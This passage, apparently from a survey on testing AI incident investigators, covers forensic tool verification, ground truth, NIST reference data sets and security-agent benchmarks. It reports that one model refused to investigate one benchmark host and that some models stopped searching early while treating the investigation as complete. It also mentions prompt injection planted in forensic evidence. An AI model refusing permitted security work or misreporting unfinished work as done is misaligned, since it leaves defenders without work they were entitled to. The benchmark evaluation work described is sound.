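An investigator that satisfies all eight might still be unfit for the job. Lyle and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks that a tool follows its design, from validation, which checks that the method is fit for its purpose. They give the analogy of a tower that was built exactly as designed but leans because the design ignored the soil. The illustrative specification does not cover, for example, whether the investigator finishes in time to be useful or whether its advice on containing the intrusion is good.

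### Where the comparison with a tool breaks down

CFTT tests one function at a time, but an AI investigator receives a goal and chooses which functions to use. The tester cannot prescribe the steps, because there are often several good ways to reach the goal. Lyle and colleagues note that even two human examiners may find different subsets of the relevant information. Most of the eight assertions therefore apply to the investigator's report, regardless of the steps that led to it.

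This freedom makes a test case less precise. If a tester plants a deleted file to see whether the investigator interprets it correctly, and the investigator never looks for deleted files, the test has measured its search rather than its interpretation. The transcript will show whether it looked. CFTT's rule for optional features doesn't help, because an investigator that had the firewall log and ignored it has missed evidence.

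Another premise is that the same input produces the same output, which allowed NIST to say that dd lost the last sector whenever the number of sectors was odd. A model, however, can give different answers to the same question. Yun and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero and fixed the random seed where they could. They caution that the output may still vary when the model runs on a provider's servers.

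A single pass is therefore weak evidence for most of the assertions, and the tester should report how many runs satisfied each one. Lyle's argument against error rates applies only in part, since some of a model's mistakes will recur on every run and others will occur only on some. The best test report would give the error rate and any conditions that seem to trigger the failure.

The harness is ordinary software, so CFTT's approach suits it better. If the harness is supposed to give read-only access, a tester can attempt every kind of write command and see whether any succeeds. This test provides stronger evidence than matching hashes after ten investigations, because the model may never have tried to write anything during them.

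Finally, CFTT's results apply to a fixed version of a tool. A laboratory can keep an old copy of dd and run it again in ten years, but it usually cannot do this with a hosted model because the provider may change or withdraw it.

Good records reduce the problem. Yun and colleagues kept the model name they requested, the name the provider returned, the prompts, the times and the raw responses. These records identify the tested system as well as an outsider can, but they can't prove that the provider changed nothing behind the same name. A laboratory could rerun a few test cases every month and before important investigations. It could also use a model with downloadable weights and keep its own copy, which is an advantage in forensic work, although that model may be less capable.

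### Can judgement be specified?

A more basic objection is that an investigation, unlike a search for "DireWolf", has no correct result that someone could write down beforehand. Which artefacts matter depends on the question, on what else the investigator has found and on what the organisation needs to know. Lyle and colleagues advise examiners to consider alternative explanations and to ask whether someone planted false evidence, but no specification can list in advance every alternative worth considering. On this view, written assertions will cover only the easy parts of the work, and developers will then build investigators that do those parts well.

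Some parts of an examiner's judgement do have right answers. In *Results from a Black-Box Study for Digital Forensic Examiners* (2022), Guttman, Laamanen and colleagues tested human examiners on two invented cases, a possible murder and a possible theft of company secrets. "Black-box" means the researchers scored the conclusions without considering how the examiners reached them. Each case had 24 multiple-choice questions. The 77 people who completed the phone case got an average of 19 right, and the 102 who completed the hard-drive case averaged about 18.5. Nobody got every question right in either case.

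One question asked whether the hard drive held any documents from a Korean word processor. The drive contained a reference file that Linux programs use to recognise document types, including Korean ones. Most commercial forensic tools misidentified a pattern in this file as an actual document. Of the 102 examiners, 31 answered correctly, 56 answered incorrectly and 15 skipped the question. The question takes judgement, because the examiner has to doubt what the tool reports, but it has a definite answer that a tester can put in an answer key.

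For another question, examiners had to use their knowledge of best practice to say whether there were any potential problems with how the phone's data had been extracted, and 50 of the 77 answered correctly. This is close to the kind of professional assessment that, according to the objection, is impossible to specify.

Experiments can also establish what an artefact means. Horsman's *Framework for Reliable Experimental Design (FRED)* says that examiners should base their interpretation of digital data on research that they plan, carry out and analyse properly. Lyle and colleagues give the example of an examiner who needs to know whether a phone ever connected to a particular car, but does not know where that model of phone stores the record. The examiner can connect another phone of the same model to a test car, then search that phone for the test car's identification number. A tester could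 use the same experiment to write a test case for an AI investigator.

The black-box study only partly supports the reply. Guttman and colleagues did not set out to measure an error rate, and they acknowledge that multiple-choice questions made the test more artificial than real casework and that they do not know whether their volunteers represent the profession. More importantly for AI investigators, the examiners were given the questions, so they had to interpret the evidence but did not have to decide what was worth asking.

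A test can partly check whether the investigator asks the right questions by giving it only an alert and then looking for the essential findings in its report. If the report on the payroll case mentions the archive leaving the network, the investigator must have asked the right question. But the tester has to have thought of that question first, so an investigator that notices something important the tester overlooked gets no credit and may lose marks.

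Perfect results are the wrong standard for an investigator. Horsman warns in *Tool testing and reliability issues in the field of digital forensics* that an error at any stage can undermine an entire investigation. But as Wickramasekara and colleagues summarise the article, the field needs accurate reporting of how reliable its tools are and where their limits lie, rather than complete accuracy all the time. The assertions about inferences, unexamined sources and open questions apply that standard to the investigator's own report, and a tester can check them even when people disagree about the best way to investigate.

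Although nobody can specify a whole investigation, testers of AI investigators should still specify the parts they can. They could adopt the compromise CFTT found for write blockers. They would check for altered evidence and invented citations on a pass-or-fail basis, and describe without a grade which alternative explanations the investigator considered and why it rejected them.

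## Ground truth and how the tester comes to know it

In the payroll example, the tester knows everything because the case is invented. With actual evidence files, a tester who writes "the intruder deleted the archive" in an answer key needs support for that claim from a source other than the investigator under test. Testers can build the evidence themselves, ask experts to label it, extract the answers with another tool, or use a real case.

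### Four sources of ground truth

In construction, the tester carries out the acts and records them. NIST's staff knew where "DireWolf" was on their disk images because they had put it there. For an intrusion, the tester plays the attacker, so nobody has to infer who logged in or when. But the record covers only what the tester meant to do. A command can fail unnoticed, Windows can change files in the background, and some acts leave no trace. Building the test data also leaves traces unrelated to the scenario.

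In expert labelling, specialists examine the evidence and write down what they find. It suits evidence that nobody staged, but experts can disagree, as SIR-Bench's labellers did about findings. They can also agree on something false. In the black-box study by Guttman and colleagues, most examiners were wrong about the Korean documents. If the researchers had treated the most common answer as correct, they would have penalised the examiners who were right.

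With extraction, the tester uses an established program's output as the key, as Wickramasekara and colleagues did for the Windows registry, so the program's errors become part of the key. Those errors may be mostly of one kind. *Verification of Digital Forensic Tools* (Lyle, 2010) reported that the tools NIST had tested so far tended to omit data and did not report nonexistent data. A key made with such a tool would be incomplete and would penalize the most thorough investigators most. But NIST had mainly tested tools that copy, protect or erase data. Tools that interpret data can also report things that don't exist, as they did with the Korean documents.

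In a real case, investigators have to infer the truth from evidence. Lyle gives the example of the BTK murders, which police solved with the help of a floppy disk. Forensic software recovered a deleted Word document from the disk. The document's metadata included the words "Christ Lutheran Church" and showed that "Dennis" had last modified it. The church's website named Dennis Rader as president of its congregation council. A tester could put these traces in an answer key, but the key would list only what the police found, and even a full confession would not reveal everything else on the disk.

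### NIST's reference data sets

NIST's *The CFReDS Project* describes the Computer Forensic Reference Data Sets, a public collection of simulated evidence with documented contents. NIST made some of the disk images, often for its tool-testing programme, and other organisations contributed the rest. NIST expected people to use the collection mainly for testing tools, checking laboratory equipment, training staff and testing their skills.

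How much documentation a data set needs depends on its use. To test string search, the tester needs the exact disk address of any target string that lies outside current files. For an investigation scenario, according to NIST, naming the file that contains the information may be enough. NIST's *Computer Forensic Reference Data Set Portal* states only that most data sets describe their "significant artifacts", which is less than a full inventory.

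An AI investigator needs a scenario to investigate, but scoring its report requires documentation closer to what a tool test needs. A script that compares reports with an answer key can't judge whether an unexpected answer is right, the way an instructor in a training course can.

Disk images for testing deleted-file recovery are among the best documented. In a presentation on how to make them, NIST (2012) recommended filling every sector of the disk with unique content and marking each sector of a file with the file's identity and the sector's position in it. If a tool recovers a file that contains a piece of another file, the tester can then tell exactly which piece.

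NIST's (2012) layout document for these images is 290 pages long. For the simplest Linux image, NIST's staff created three small text files in each of three partitions, set their dates and deleted one file from each partition. The document gives the time of each deletion. One of the deleted files, Bellatrix.txt, had 712 bytes in sectors 7231 and 7232, and its metadata was still available after the deletion.

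The next image shows why the tester has to inspect the result as well as record the steps. It tests the recovery of files split into two fragments. To split each file, NIST's staff created it, created another one after it and then added data to the first. This worked as planned in one partition. In another, which had an older file system and a much longer file, the file ended up in four separate ranges of sectors, so an answer key based only on the plan would have been wrong.

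Wickramasekara and colleagues found that even these records lacked the sector numbers of most files for five of the test cases, which include overwritten files, large numbers of deletions and chaotic activity. These are also the cases where it is hardest to work out afterwards what a tool should have recovered.

The Hacking Case is a scenario rather than a test of one function. In the story, someone finds an abandoned Dell notebook in September 2004, along with a wireless card and a homemade antenna. Investigators suspect the notebook belongs to Greg Schardt, known online as "Mr. Evil", who is said to have intercepted people's internet traffic near public hotspots. The names are fictional. The examiner has to find hacking software, evidence of its use and a link to Schardt.

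NIST's answer key covers 31 questions. Some are routine, such as the operating system (Windows XP) and the time zone. Others are closer to what an investigator would ask, such as which file proves that Schardt is Mr. Evil (a settings file from Look@LAN, a program for exploring networks) and which file holds the intercepted traffic. The key lists traces but does not record the acts that produced them, so a tester cannot use it to check a claim about anything the questions leave out.

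### What happened and what survived

NIST's *Data Leakage Case* (2018) has both kinds of record. In its scenario, a manager steals confidential files for a rival company over three days in March 2015. NIST's staff acted this out on a virtual Windows 7 computer with two USB sticks and CDs. The document contains a timed log of what they did and, separately, 60 questions about the traces, with possible answers.

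Comparing the log with the answers shows how much the two can differ:

| What the log records | What the answers list |
|---|---|
| The manager opened CCleaner, a program that removes traces of computer use, and closed it without using it | CCleaner ran at 11:15:50 |
| He copied a folder containing 20 files to a USB stick | 17 files recovered from the stick |
| He deleted e-mails over about ten minutes from 11:00 | Deleted e-mails, with no time of deletion |

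An investigator who finds a record that CCleaner ran should report that it ran and that this record alone does not establish whether it removed anything. The investigator might easily report instead that the manager used it to destroy evidence. The log shows that this claim is false, but the answers do not.

For the USB stick, NIST inferred the list of 17 copied files from what its staff could recover, and it does not explain the other three. An investigator with only the computer would have even less to work with. Two kinds of Windows record can show which files and folders a user opened, but they contain an entry for only one of the 17, a file that, according to the log, the manager opened on the stick to check the copy. It would be unfair to expect such an investigator to name the other 16 from those records.

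Deletion makes it especially hard to predict whether evidence will survive. Lyle (2012), in *A Strategy for Testing Metadata Based Deleted File Recovery Tools*, explains that many file systems leave a deleted file's content in place and mark its space as available for new files, so the content's survival depends on what the computer writes there later. In the payroll case, the tester knows that the intruder deleted the archive. But if Windows had reused all the space that held evidence of the deletion, that evidence would be gone, and even a report that included everything an investigator could find would have a recall of 9/10, or 0.90.

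The tester therefore needs both a record of acts and a list of surviving traces. The record helps decide whether a finding is true. The list determines what a good investigator should have found, so the tester should calculate recall from it alone. To make the list, the tester has to examine the finished image, usually with a forensic tool or an expert's help, so construction still has some of the weaknesses of the other sources.

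### SecRespond's ten compromised hosts

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) constructed whole intrusions for *SecRespond*, a benchmark from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They built ten cloud servers, eight running Linux and two running Windows, and attacked each in a different way. They chose the scenarios to resemble the mix of problems on 372 real compromised hosts.

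Each host went through twelve stages. The researchers designed the attack, wrote the scripts for it, selected and set up the victim server, and checked that it was ready. They saved a snapshot of the clean disk, prepared the attacking machine, ran the attack and verified that it had worked. They then collected the alerts and scan results from a security product, validated the repair and saved a snapshot of the compromised disk. Human experts reviewed the plan, the scripts, the alerts and the finished host.

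The attacks came over the network and exploited real weaknesses. Placing malicious files directly on the disk would have been easier, but it would not have left the log entries and other side effects of a real break-in. A tester can also compare the clean snapshot with the final one to see what changed. The resulting list of changes is not a finished answer key, because a running server also changes its own files.

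The researchers designed the attacks so that 30 to 40 per cent of the actions would trigger alerts and the rest would leave only changes on the disk. The investigator receives the compromised disk, the alerts and the scan results. It has to write reports on the intrusion, the software vulnerabilities and the insecure settings, plus a plan for repairing the server.

Security experts wrote 280 checkpoints for the ten hosts. For detection, a checkpoint is worth up to three points: one for identifying the problem, one for citing specific evidence and one for attributing it correctly. For planning, it is worth up to two: one if the repair is correct and one if it is complete. Some checkpoints count towards only one of the two scores. A model can find a problem and still lose points for not supporting it, so the detection score differs from recall.

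Wang and colleagues tested 23 models in the same harness, OpenCode. These are some of the results:

| Model | Detection (%) | Planning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0 | 65.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0 | 54.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8 | 31.5 |

Opus 4.7 has the best scores, but they cover only nine hosts because it refused to investigate the tenth. On the same nine, Opus 4.6 averages 77.9 per cent for detection, so Opus 4.7 keeps a small lead. No model got full marks on any host. The benchmark dates from July 2026 and all its models are from the first half of that year or earlier, so the scores don't show what the best models can do now.

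The models were weakest at detecting persistence, the changes an intruder makes to keep access after a restart or a cleanup. They averaged 58.8 per cent on persistence and 75.4 per cent on malicious files, processes and network addresses. The easiest of the ten hosts overall had a well-known flaw in Log4j, a Java logging library. Its alerts covered a malicious scheduled job, which most models found. The attacker had also added a login key and a script that ran at every login. Neither raised an alert, and only the GPT models found them.

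A traditional scanner, run on the same disks, scored 2.1 per cent on persistence, so even the weaker models were a large improvement. Giving Opus 4.7 a general routine for investigating and repairing a server, without any answers, raised its persistence detection from 68 to 88 per cent. With the same routine, however, GLM-5.1's detection score on one host fell by 12 points. SecRespond therefore partly measures how well the model was instructed.

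Three AI models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, marked the reports, and the researchers averaged their scores. Each pair of judges gave the same score on 72 to 75 per cent of checkpoints. All three were also among the models under test, but none scored its own family noticeably higher. A human expert then marked reports against 60 of the checkpoints without seeing the AI scores. The expert's marks and the AI scores correlated at 0.96, and the AI judges were slightly stricter.

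This is good evidence that the judges applied the checkpoints properly, although it rests on one expert, but it doesn't show that the checkpoints are right or complete. The researchers know how they attacked each server, but deciding what a report must mention takes expert judgement. For example, one checkpoint on several hosts requires a comprehensive search for persistence, and nearly every model scored close to zero on it. That checkpoint sets a standard for how to investigate, and other experts might set a different one.

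SecRespond also shows that building a test case leaves its own traces in the evidence. The instructions for the Windows hosts warn the investigator that login keys with a certain label, and the logins that used them, belong to the test platform and not to the attacker. A careful investigator might otherwise have reported the testers as intruders, but the warning also reveals that the case is a test.

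### When the key is incomplete

A scorer that treats everything outside the key as false will penalize an investigator for finding something the tester overlooked. Suppose the payroll intruder also mistyped the password once, opened the clerk's calendar, listed the other computers on the network and checked the free disk space, and that these four small actions left traces but are not in the key.

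The report from the earlier example, report A, has eight findings, of which six match the key and two are false. A second investigator writes report B, with twelve findings. Six match the key, four are the small things above and two are false. Against the original key, B's precision is

6 / (6 + 4 + 2) = 0.50

but ten of its twelve findings are true, so its real precision is

(6 + 4) / (6 + 4 + 2) ≈ 0.83

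Adding the four missing entries to the key changes which report looks better:

| Report and key | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original key (10 entries) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| B, original key (10 entries) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| A, corrected key (14 entries) | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| B, corrected key (14 entries) | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Published answer keys have gaps. One question in the Hacking Case asks for six installed programs that may be used for hacking. NIST's answer lists seven but omits mIRC, the chat program the user used to visit a channel called "Elite.hackers", though an investigator could reasonably mention it. The last question is whether the computer has any viruses, and the whole answer is "Yes", so if an investigator names a particular virus, the key can't be used to check the name.

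SecRespond avoids the problem by awarding points only for its checkpoints and not calculating precision. An investigator does not lose points for a true finding that the experts did not think of. It also does not lose points for a false finding, such as accusing innocent staff, unless the finding concerns a checkpoint, where a judge can set the detection score to zero for an invented file or log. This approach is reasonable for measuring what investigators miss, but it can't show whether their reports are safe to act on.

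A better remedy is adjudication, in which a person checks each unmatched finding against the evidence and the record of acts before it counts as false. The adjudicator should not know which system produced the finding. True findings that matter to the case go into the key. True but trivial ones, such as the version of Windows, should count neither for nor against the report, since otherwise an investigator could raise its precision by adding more of them. Some findings will remain undecided, and the tester can report a range. If the adjudicator could not settle one of B's four extra findings, B's precision would be between 9/12 and 10/12, or 0.75 and 0.83.

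The tester should then publish the corrected key with a version number and rescore the earlier reports. NIST published corrected, numbered versions of the key for the Data Leakage Case. It released the first version in June 2015 and added details about copied files to the log in November 2016. In July 2018 it added entries to the answer about which programs had run and corrected some wrong information there. Anyone who scored an investigator on that question in 2016 may have marked true findings as false, so testers should always report the key's version with the score.

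Adjudication can introduce its own bias. Report A's recall fell from 0.60 to 0.43, although the report had not changed, because all the new entries in the key came from B. That is fair if the adjudicator also checked A's unmatched findings, but a tester who checks only one system's findings will bias the key toward that system. It is best to pool the unmatched findings from every system and adjudicate them together. The key may still be incomplete, since the pool won't include anything that every system missed.

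The main drawback is the work involved. Wang and colleagues had at least 229 sets of reports, from 23 models on ten hosts, less one refusal. Checking every unmatched statement in them by hand would have taken a very long time. A tester with that many reports could adjudicate a random sample from each system and give the resulting precision as an estimate.

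## Ordinary activity, false alarms and realistic evidence

Most of what an investigator reads on a compromised computer has nothing to do with the intrusion. In the payroll case, the disk image and logs would hold weeks of the clerk's own logins, emails and files, along with traces of the nightly backup that the report wrongly attributed to the intruder. A test corpus needs this ordinary activity, as well as cases in which nobody broke in.

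### Cases with no attack

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) builds AuditBench from 51 sets of operating-system logs, 15 of which contain no attack. One task is to decide whether the logs record a real attack or a false alarm. In the part of this task that uses logs from DARPA, the US defence research agency, all five models tested recognised all five attacks. The models also read ten sets of attack-free logs, split into 145 chunks because they were too long to read at once.

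| Model | Attacks recognised | Innocent chunks flagged as attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 (8%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 (8%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 of 5 | 24 of 145 (17%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 of 5 | 115 of 145 (79%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 5 | 116 of 145 (80%) |

The five models would have tied if the test had not included innocent logs. A model got credit for an attack if it flagged any chunk of that case, and each case had at least three chunks. A program that flagged 80 per cent of chunks at random would miss a three-chunk case only about once in 125 tries, so Gemini's perfect score is very weak evidence that it could recognise the attacks. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may flag fewer innocent logs.

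The 15 innocent cases came from three sources. The researchers acted out five, for example by installing software or browsing the web. They took five more from random minutes on machines that the attackers in DARPA's exercise never touched. For the last five, they ran Velox, a published intrusion detector, on logs from before the first attack, so every alarm was false. They then kept the 20 seconds of activity around each of five alarms. This third method suits an AI investigator best, because an investigator's work usually starts with an alert.

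In 18 of the 19 false alarms that four or more models agreed on, the models' reasoning relied heavily on the names of files, programs or tasks. One innocent scheduled task was called "clear_logs" and ran a file named "DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat", which several models took as proof of an intruder covering their tracks. The payroll intruder, by contrast, chose the dull name "UpdateCheck". A corpus should include both harmless items with suspicious names and malicious items with ordinary ones. Otherwise, an investigator can do well by judging items by their names.

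### What realism has to preserve

A simulated company can have a logo, a staff directory and believable emails and still make a poor test. Evidence is realistic enough if it preserves whatever makes the investigator's task hard in practice. Four properties matter most:

| Property | Example from the payroll case | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Weeks of logs from every computer in the company | The investigator can read everything and never has to choose where to look |
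| Mixture | The clerk's colleagues keep working during the intrusion | Everything that happens during the attack belongs to the attack |
| Gaps | The file server keeps its logs for only a few days | The investigator never has to admit that evidence is missing |
| Look-alikes | A colleague logs in from abroad while on holiday | The investigator can safely treat anything unusual as hostile |

Anand and colleagues staged attacks in their own laboratory while nobody else was using the machines, so the attacks were not mixed with ordinary user activity. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all five instances of an intruder moving from one computer to another in that data. In DARPA's logs, which also recorded other activity around the attacks, it found 6 of 19, and the best model found 7. This drop is what one would expect if other activity makes attacks harder to find, although the two datasets also differ in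 other ways. SecRespond represents gaps in detection better, because most of its attackers' actions raise no alert.

A look-alike is a fair test only if the evidence can settle the question. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) note in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that some events remain ambiguous until the investigator knows, for instance, whether someone had approved maintenance that day. The tester should therefore include the maintenance record or the colleague's holiday request in the evidence. Otherwise, the answer key should list "the evidence doesn't settle the matter" as the correct answer.

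Evidence comes from the party under investigation and may contain text planted to mislead a model. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) found in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* that no existing forensic benchmark covers this risk, so a corpus should include such cases.

### LEGION's simulated companies

LEGION, a benchmark by Amouyal and colleagues at Legion Security, is the most deliberate attempt so far to build look-alikes into a corpus. Both companies under attack are simulated. Meridian is a healthcare network with just over 300 employees and 600,000 recorded events, and NexusTech has more than two million events. Each simulated employee has their own devices, usual addresses and working hours, so a login at 22:30 is normal for a nurse starting a night shift but odd for a compliance analyst.

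The simulator adds four kinds of innocent activity that resemble an attack:

| Look-alike | Details | What it resembles | Rate setting at Meridian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late-night work | Mostly senior staff, including surgeons | An intruder active while the office is closed | 0.10 |
| Login while travelling | Executives and sales staff, half the time on an unknown device | A stolen password | 0.04 |
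| Bulk file operation | About four times the usual number of files | Data theft | 0.05 |
| Failed logins followed by a success | Any employee, with four failures on average | Password guessing | 0.06 |

A security expert wrote 74 attack templates. Four describe attacks that last minutes, 44 attacks that last hours and 26 campaigns that last several days. The attacks include a stolen login session, ransomware and an employee who copies files before resigning. For each run, the software picks a new victim, new attacker addresses and new times. The researchers ran every template five times at Meridian and half of them five times at NexusTech.

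They compared five agent designs, all using GPT-5.5 with at most 20 model calls. The first and simplest alternated freely between reasoning and using tools. The second had to write down its reasoning before each tool call, and the third had to make a plan first. The fourth received criticism of its draft report and then investigated further, and the fifth divided the work among specialists.

The designs performed similarly. They reported 91 to 96 per cent of the expected findings, so their accounts of what happened were generally correct. Their lists of indicators of compromise were less reliable, with a recall of 0.82 to 0.88 but a precision of only 0.61 to 0.72.

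The researchers then tripled the look-alikes and, separately, the number of events per employee. They did this for one design, the one that writes down its reasoning, at Meridian:

| Version | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Three times the look-alikes | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Three times the events | 0.86 | 0.65 |

The experiment by Amouyal and colleagues shows that look-alikes barely affect the list of indicators, but it does not support their broader conclusion that added noise does not influence the model's performance. Their precision score counts only network addresses, domains, web links and email addresses. If an agent saw a surgeon's bulk file operation and wrongly accused the surgeon of stealing patient records, the error would be serious, but precision would stay the same because the accusation adds no address to the list. Of the four look-alikes, only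 the travel login is designed to introduce an unfamiliar address. Agents may still be misreading the look-alikes elsewhere in the report.

The agents did worst when the attack looked like ordinary work. In the case of an employee who downloaded files before resigning, they reported 52 to 72 per cent of the expected findings, depending on the design. In the case of a fraud that used weeks of normal-looking emails to divert an invoice payment, they reported 38 to 75 per cent.

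The researchers also compared the agents with a fixed workflow, which ran one of four set sequences of 13 to 19 steps, depending on the source of the alert, and used the model only once, to write the report. They report that the agents did significantly better on recall and on F1 for indicators, but they give no figures, so readers cannot tell how much the agents gained from choosing their own steps. The result is plausible, since a fixed sequence cannot follow an unexpected lead.

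LEGION's reported recall may also be too high. Its tool for looking up suspicious addresses draws on the benchmark's own ground truth and, in the main experiments, names the attack an address belongs to. A real lookup service may have no record of a new attacker's address. When the researchers limited the tool's answers to "malicious" or "benign" and removed the tools that detect suspicious behaviour, recall for the same design fell from 0.88 to 0.82 and precision rose from 0.69 to 0.72. The lookup tool still used the ground truth to identify malicious addresses in this test.

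Every LEGION case contains an attack, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an agent accuses someone when no attack has happened. Legion Security could fix this fairly easily by giving the agents alerts about the look-alikes alone.

### Searching raw logs

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tests agents without giving them an alert, which would tell them roughly where and when to start. The agents must query a database of 75,000 to 135,000 raw Windows log records to find the exact times of the malicious events. The attacks come from public recordings of 106 attack procedures. A simulator shifts the times and disguises the names, which makes it harder for a model to recognise a recording from its training data.

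The researchers tested five models on 26 simulated campaigns. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged 3.8 per cent of the malicious events on average. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the events in every category of attacker behaviour, such as stealing passwords or moving between machines. Opus reached the 50 per cent threshold in 5 of 13 categories, and the other four models did not reach it in any.

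How bad these results are depends largely on what the score counts. The benchmark comes from Simbian, a company that sells AI security agents. In announcing a larger test with eleven models, Simbian said that Opus 4.6 detected an average of 46 per cent of the attack evidence per category. *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, an article from the security conference Black Hat MEA, gives the same 46 per cent as a "coverage" score but reports that Opus found only 4.49 per cent of the flags, or individual malicious events.

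The gap probably arises because one act by an intruder can produce many log records. A good incident report would describe the act once and cite a record or two, while this benchmark expects the agent to submit the time of every record and allows it only 50 queries. The 3.8 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how much an investigator's report would leave out. The researchers also derived the answer key from detection rules written in Sigma, a common format, so any errors in those rules carry over into the key.

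Even 46 per cent is low, though, and some models stopped before using all their queries, treating the investigation as complete. Simbian sells a sophisticated harness and argues that models need one to do this work, so the low scores help its case. The scores also apply only to models from early 2026 in a very simple harness. The benchmark is valuable mainly because it doesn't start from an alert, so it tests whether an investigator can find an attack nobody has noticed.

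One five-minute case in AuditBench produced 1,229,728 lines of raw logs, which a standard program condensed to 5,198. Where the raw logs were short enough to use, Anand and colleagues tested the models on both versions. When the task was to find how an intruder kept access, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 0.47 on the condensed logs and 1.00 on the raw ones, while Llama 4 Maverick had 0.57 on the condensed logs and 0.33 on the raw ones. The test had only five attacks, so these differences may be partly due to chance. Still, a corpus should keep the raw logs, because a tester who has only the condensed ones cannot find out whether condensing them caused a model's mistakes.

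### Real logs or synthetic ones

The best argument for using real logs is that they contain things no tester would think to invent. A tester inventing innocent activity would probably not name a harmless task "clear_logs", for example. Real logs also contain each kind of activity in the right proportion, including routine activity.

Nobody knows for certain what real logs contain. Most of the models shared 19 false alarms, and Anand and colleagues found four that security teams might reasonably judge differently, involving actions such as turning off integrity checks or changing the spam settings in Outlook. They kept DARPA's official label of "benign". Even for DARPA's staged attacks, the official times often differed from the logs by seconds, and three researchers had to match the two by hand.

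Privacy is the other obstacle, because a company's logs record what its staff and customers do. According to Amouyal and colleagues, most security benchmarks with real logs are either small enough for a model to memorise or so restricted by privacy that their makers had to infer which events were attacks.

With synthetic evidence, the tester knows who did what, can publish everything and can generate a new version for each test. The tester can also change one thing at a time, for example by tripling the number of logins from travelling staff and keeping everything else the same, which nobody could do at a real hospital.

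Synthetic evidence may contain giveaways, meaning differences between attacks and ordinary activity that would not exist in practice. LEGION may have one. Its software removes a hidden field that marks attack events, but one sample attack record has the description "New Authenticator app registered from attacker session". If the agents can read that description, they can identify the event as part of an attack without investigating it.

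For their benchmark, Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of logs recorded in a test network and selected 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. Five agent designs using GPT-4.1 each missed between 40 and 70 per cent of the attack alerts. The researchers then built their own design, AIDA, in which separate agents propose a verdict, challenge it and decide. AIDA missed 3.1 per cent of the attack alerts and had an F1 score of 0.958.

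However, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules for web server errors, and no benign alert in the sample came from either rule. A filter that reported every alert from those two rules and dismissed the rest, without investigating any of them, would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.98 (220/225) and an F1 of 0.99, which is better than AIDA's.

This doesn't prove that AIDA relied on the pattern. The other five designs evidently did not rely on it, or they would have missed far fewer attacks. AIDA also caught 19 of 20 attacks in a second set of logs with different attacks. But both sets belong to the same family of test data, and the researchers say that independently collected logs would be a further test.

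Testers can check their corpus for giveaways by running a crude filter that uses only the alert's type, the time of day or the length of a file name. If the filter does nearly as well as the investigator, the corpus needs more work.

A test corpus works best with both synthetic intrusions and real false alarms, because they suit different measurements. Synthetic intrusions are better for measuring recall, which requires the tester to know everything the intruder did. Real false alarms are better for measuring how often an investigator accuses innocent people, because that rate depends on how varied ordinary activity is. Inserting a staged attack into real logs provides some of both advantages, but the tester must check that the inserted records don't stand out.

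### When attacks are rare

Test corpora usually contain far more attacks than real alerts do, which makes precision look better than it will be in use. Begimher and colleagues reported that their agent caught 97.1 per cent of attacks and dismissed 73.4 per cent of false alarms. It therefore treated the other 26.6 per cent of false alarms as attacks. On a corpus with 475 attacks and 319 false alarms, an agent with these rates would report about 461 real attacks and 85 false ones:

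precision = 461 / (461 + 85) ≈ 0.84

Now suppose that only one alert in a hundred is real. This rate is an assumption, and the true figure varies between organisations. Among 10,000 alerts there would be 100 attacks, of which the agent would catch about 97. It would also report 26.6 per cent of the 9,900 false alarms, or about 2,633:

precision = 97 / (97 + 2,633) ≈ 0.036

The agent is the same, but now about 27 of every 28 attacks it reports are false. In general, if s is the share of alerts that are real, r the share of attacks the agent catches and f the share of false alarms it wrongly reports, then

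precision = s × r / (s × r + (1 − s) × f)

With r = 0.971 and f = 0.266, precision depends heavily on s:

| Share of alerts that are real | Precision | False reports for each real attack reported |
|---|---|---|
| 475 in 794 | 84% | 0.2 |
| 1 in 10 | 29% | 2.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 3.6% | 27 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 274 |

An agent with a precision of 3.6 per cent can still be useful. It would cut the 10,000 alerts to about 2,730 while missing only three of the 100 attacks, which would save a security team a lot of reading. But it is too imprecise to be trusted to lock accounts or disconnect computers on its own.

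If one alert in a hundred is real, an agent that catches 97.1 per cent of attacks must also dismiss about 99 per cent of false alarms for half of its reports to be right. Doing both is hard; in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a model closed about 90 per cent of false alarms but also closed between a third and a half of the alerts in which it could see evidence of an attack.

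AIDA came closer. In its second test, 20 of 337 alerts were attacks, and its scores imply that it dismissed all but 2 of the 317 false alarms, or 99.4 per cent. Two more mistakes would have put that rate below 99 per cent.

These calculations assume that the agent would face the same kinds of false alarm in use as in the test. In AIDA's second test, 124 of the 317 false alarms were successful logins to a mail server, and AIDA dismissed them all. If a company's software already filtered out such logins, the remaining false alarms would be harder to dismiss, and the agent's dismissal rate would probably fall. Testers should report the two rates separately and break down the false alarms by type, so that each organisation can calculate precision from its own share of real attacks.

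## Matching a written report to an answer key

Because an answer key is a list and an investigator's report is prose, a person or a program has to decide which sentences in the report correspond to which entries in the key before anyone can calculate precision or recall. The same report can score differently under different matching rules.

### One finding in three wordings

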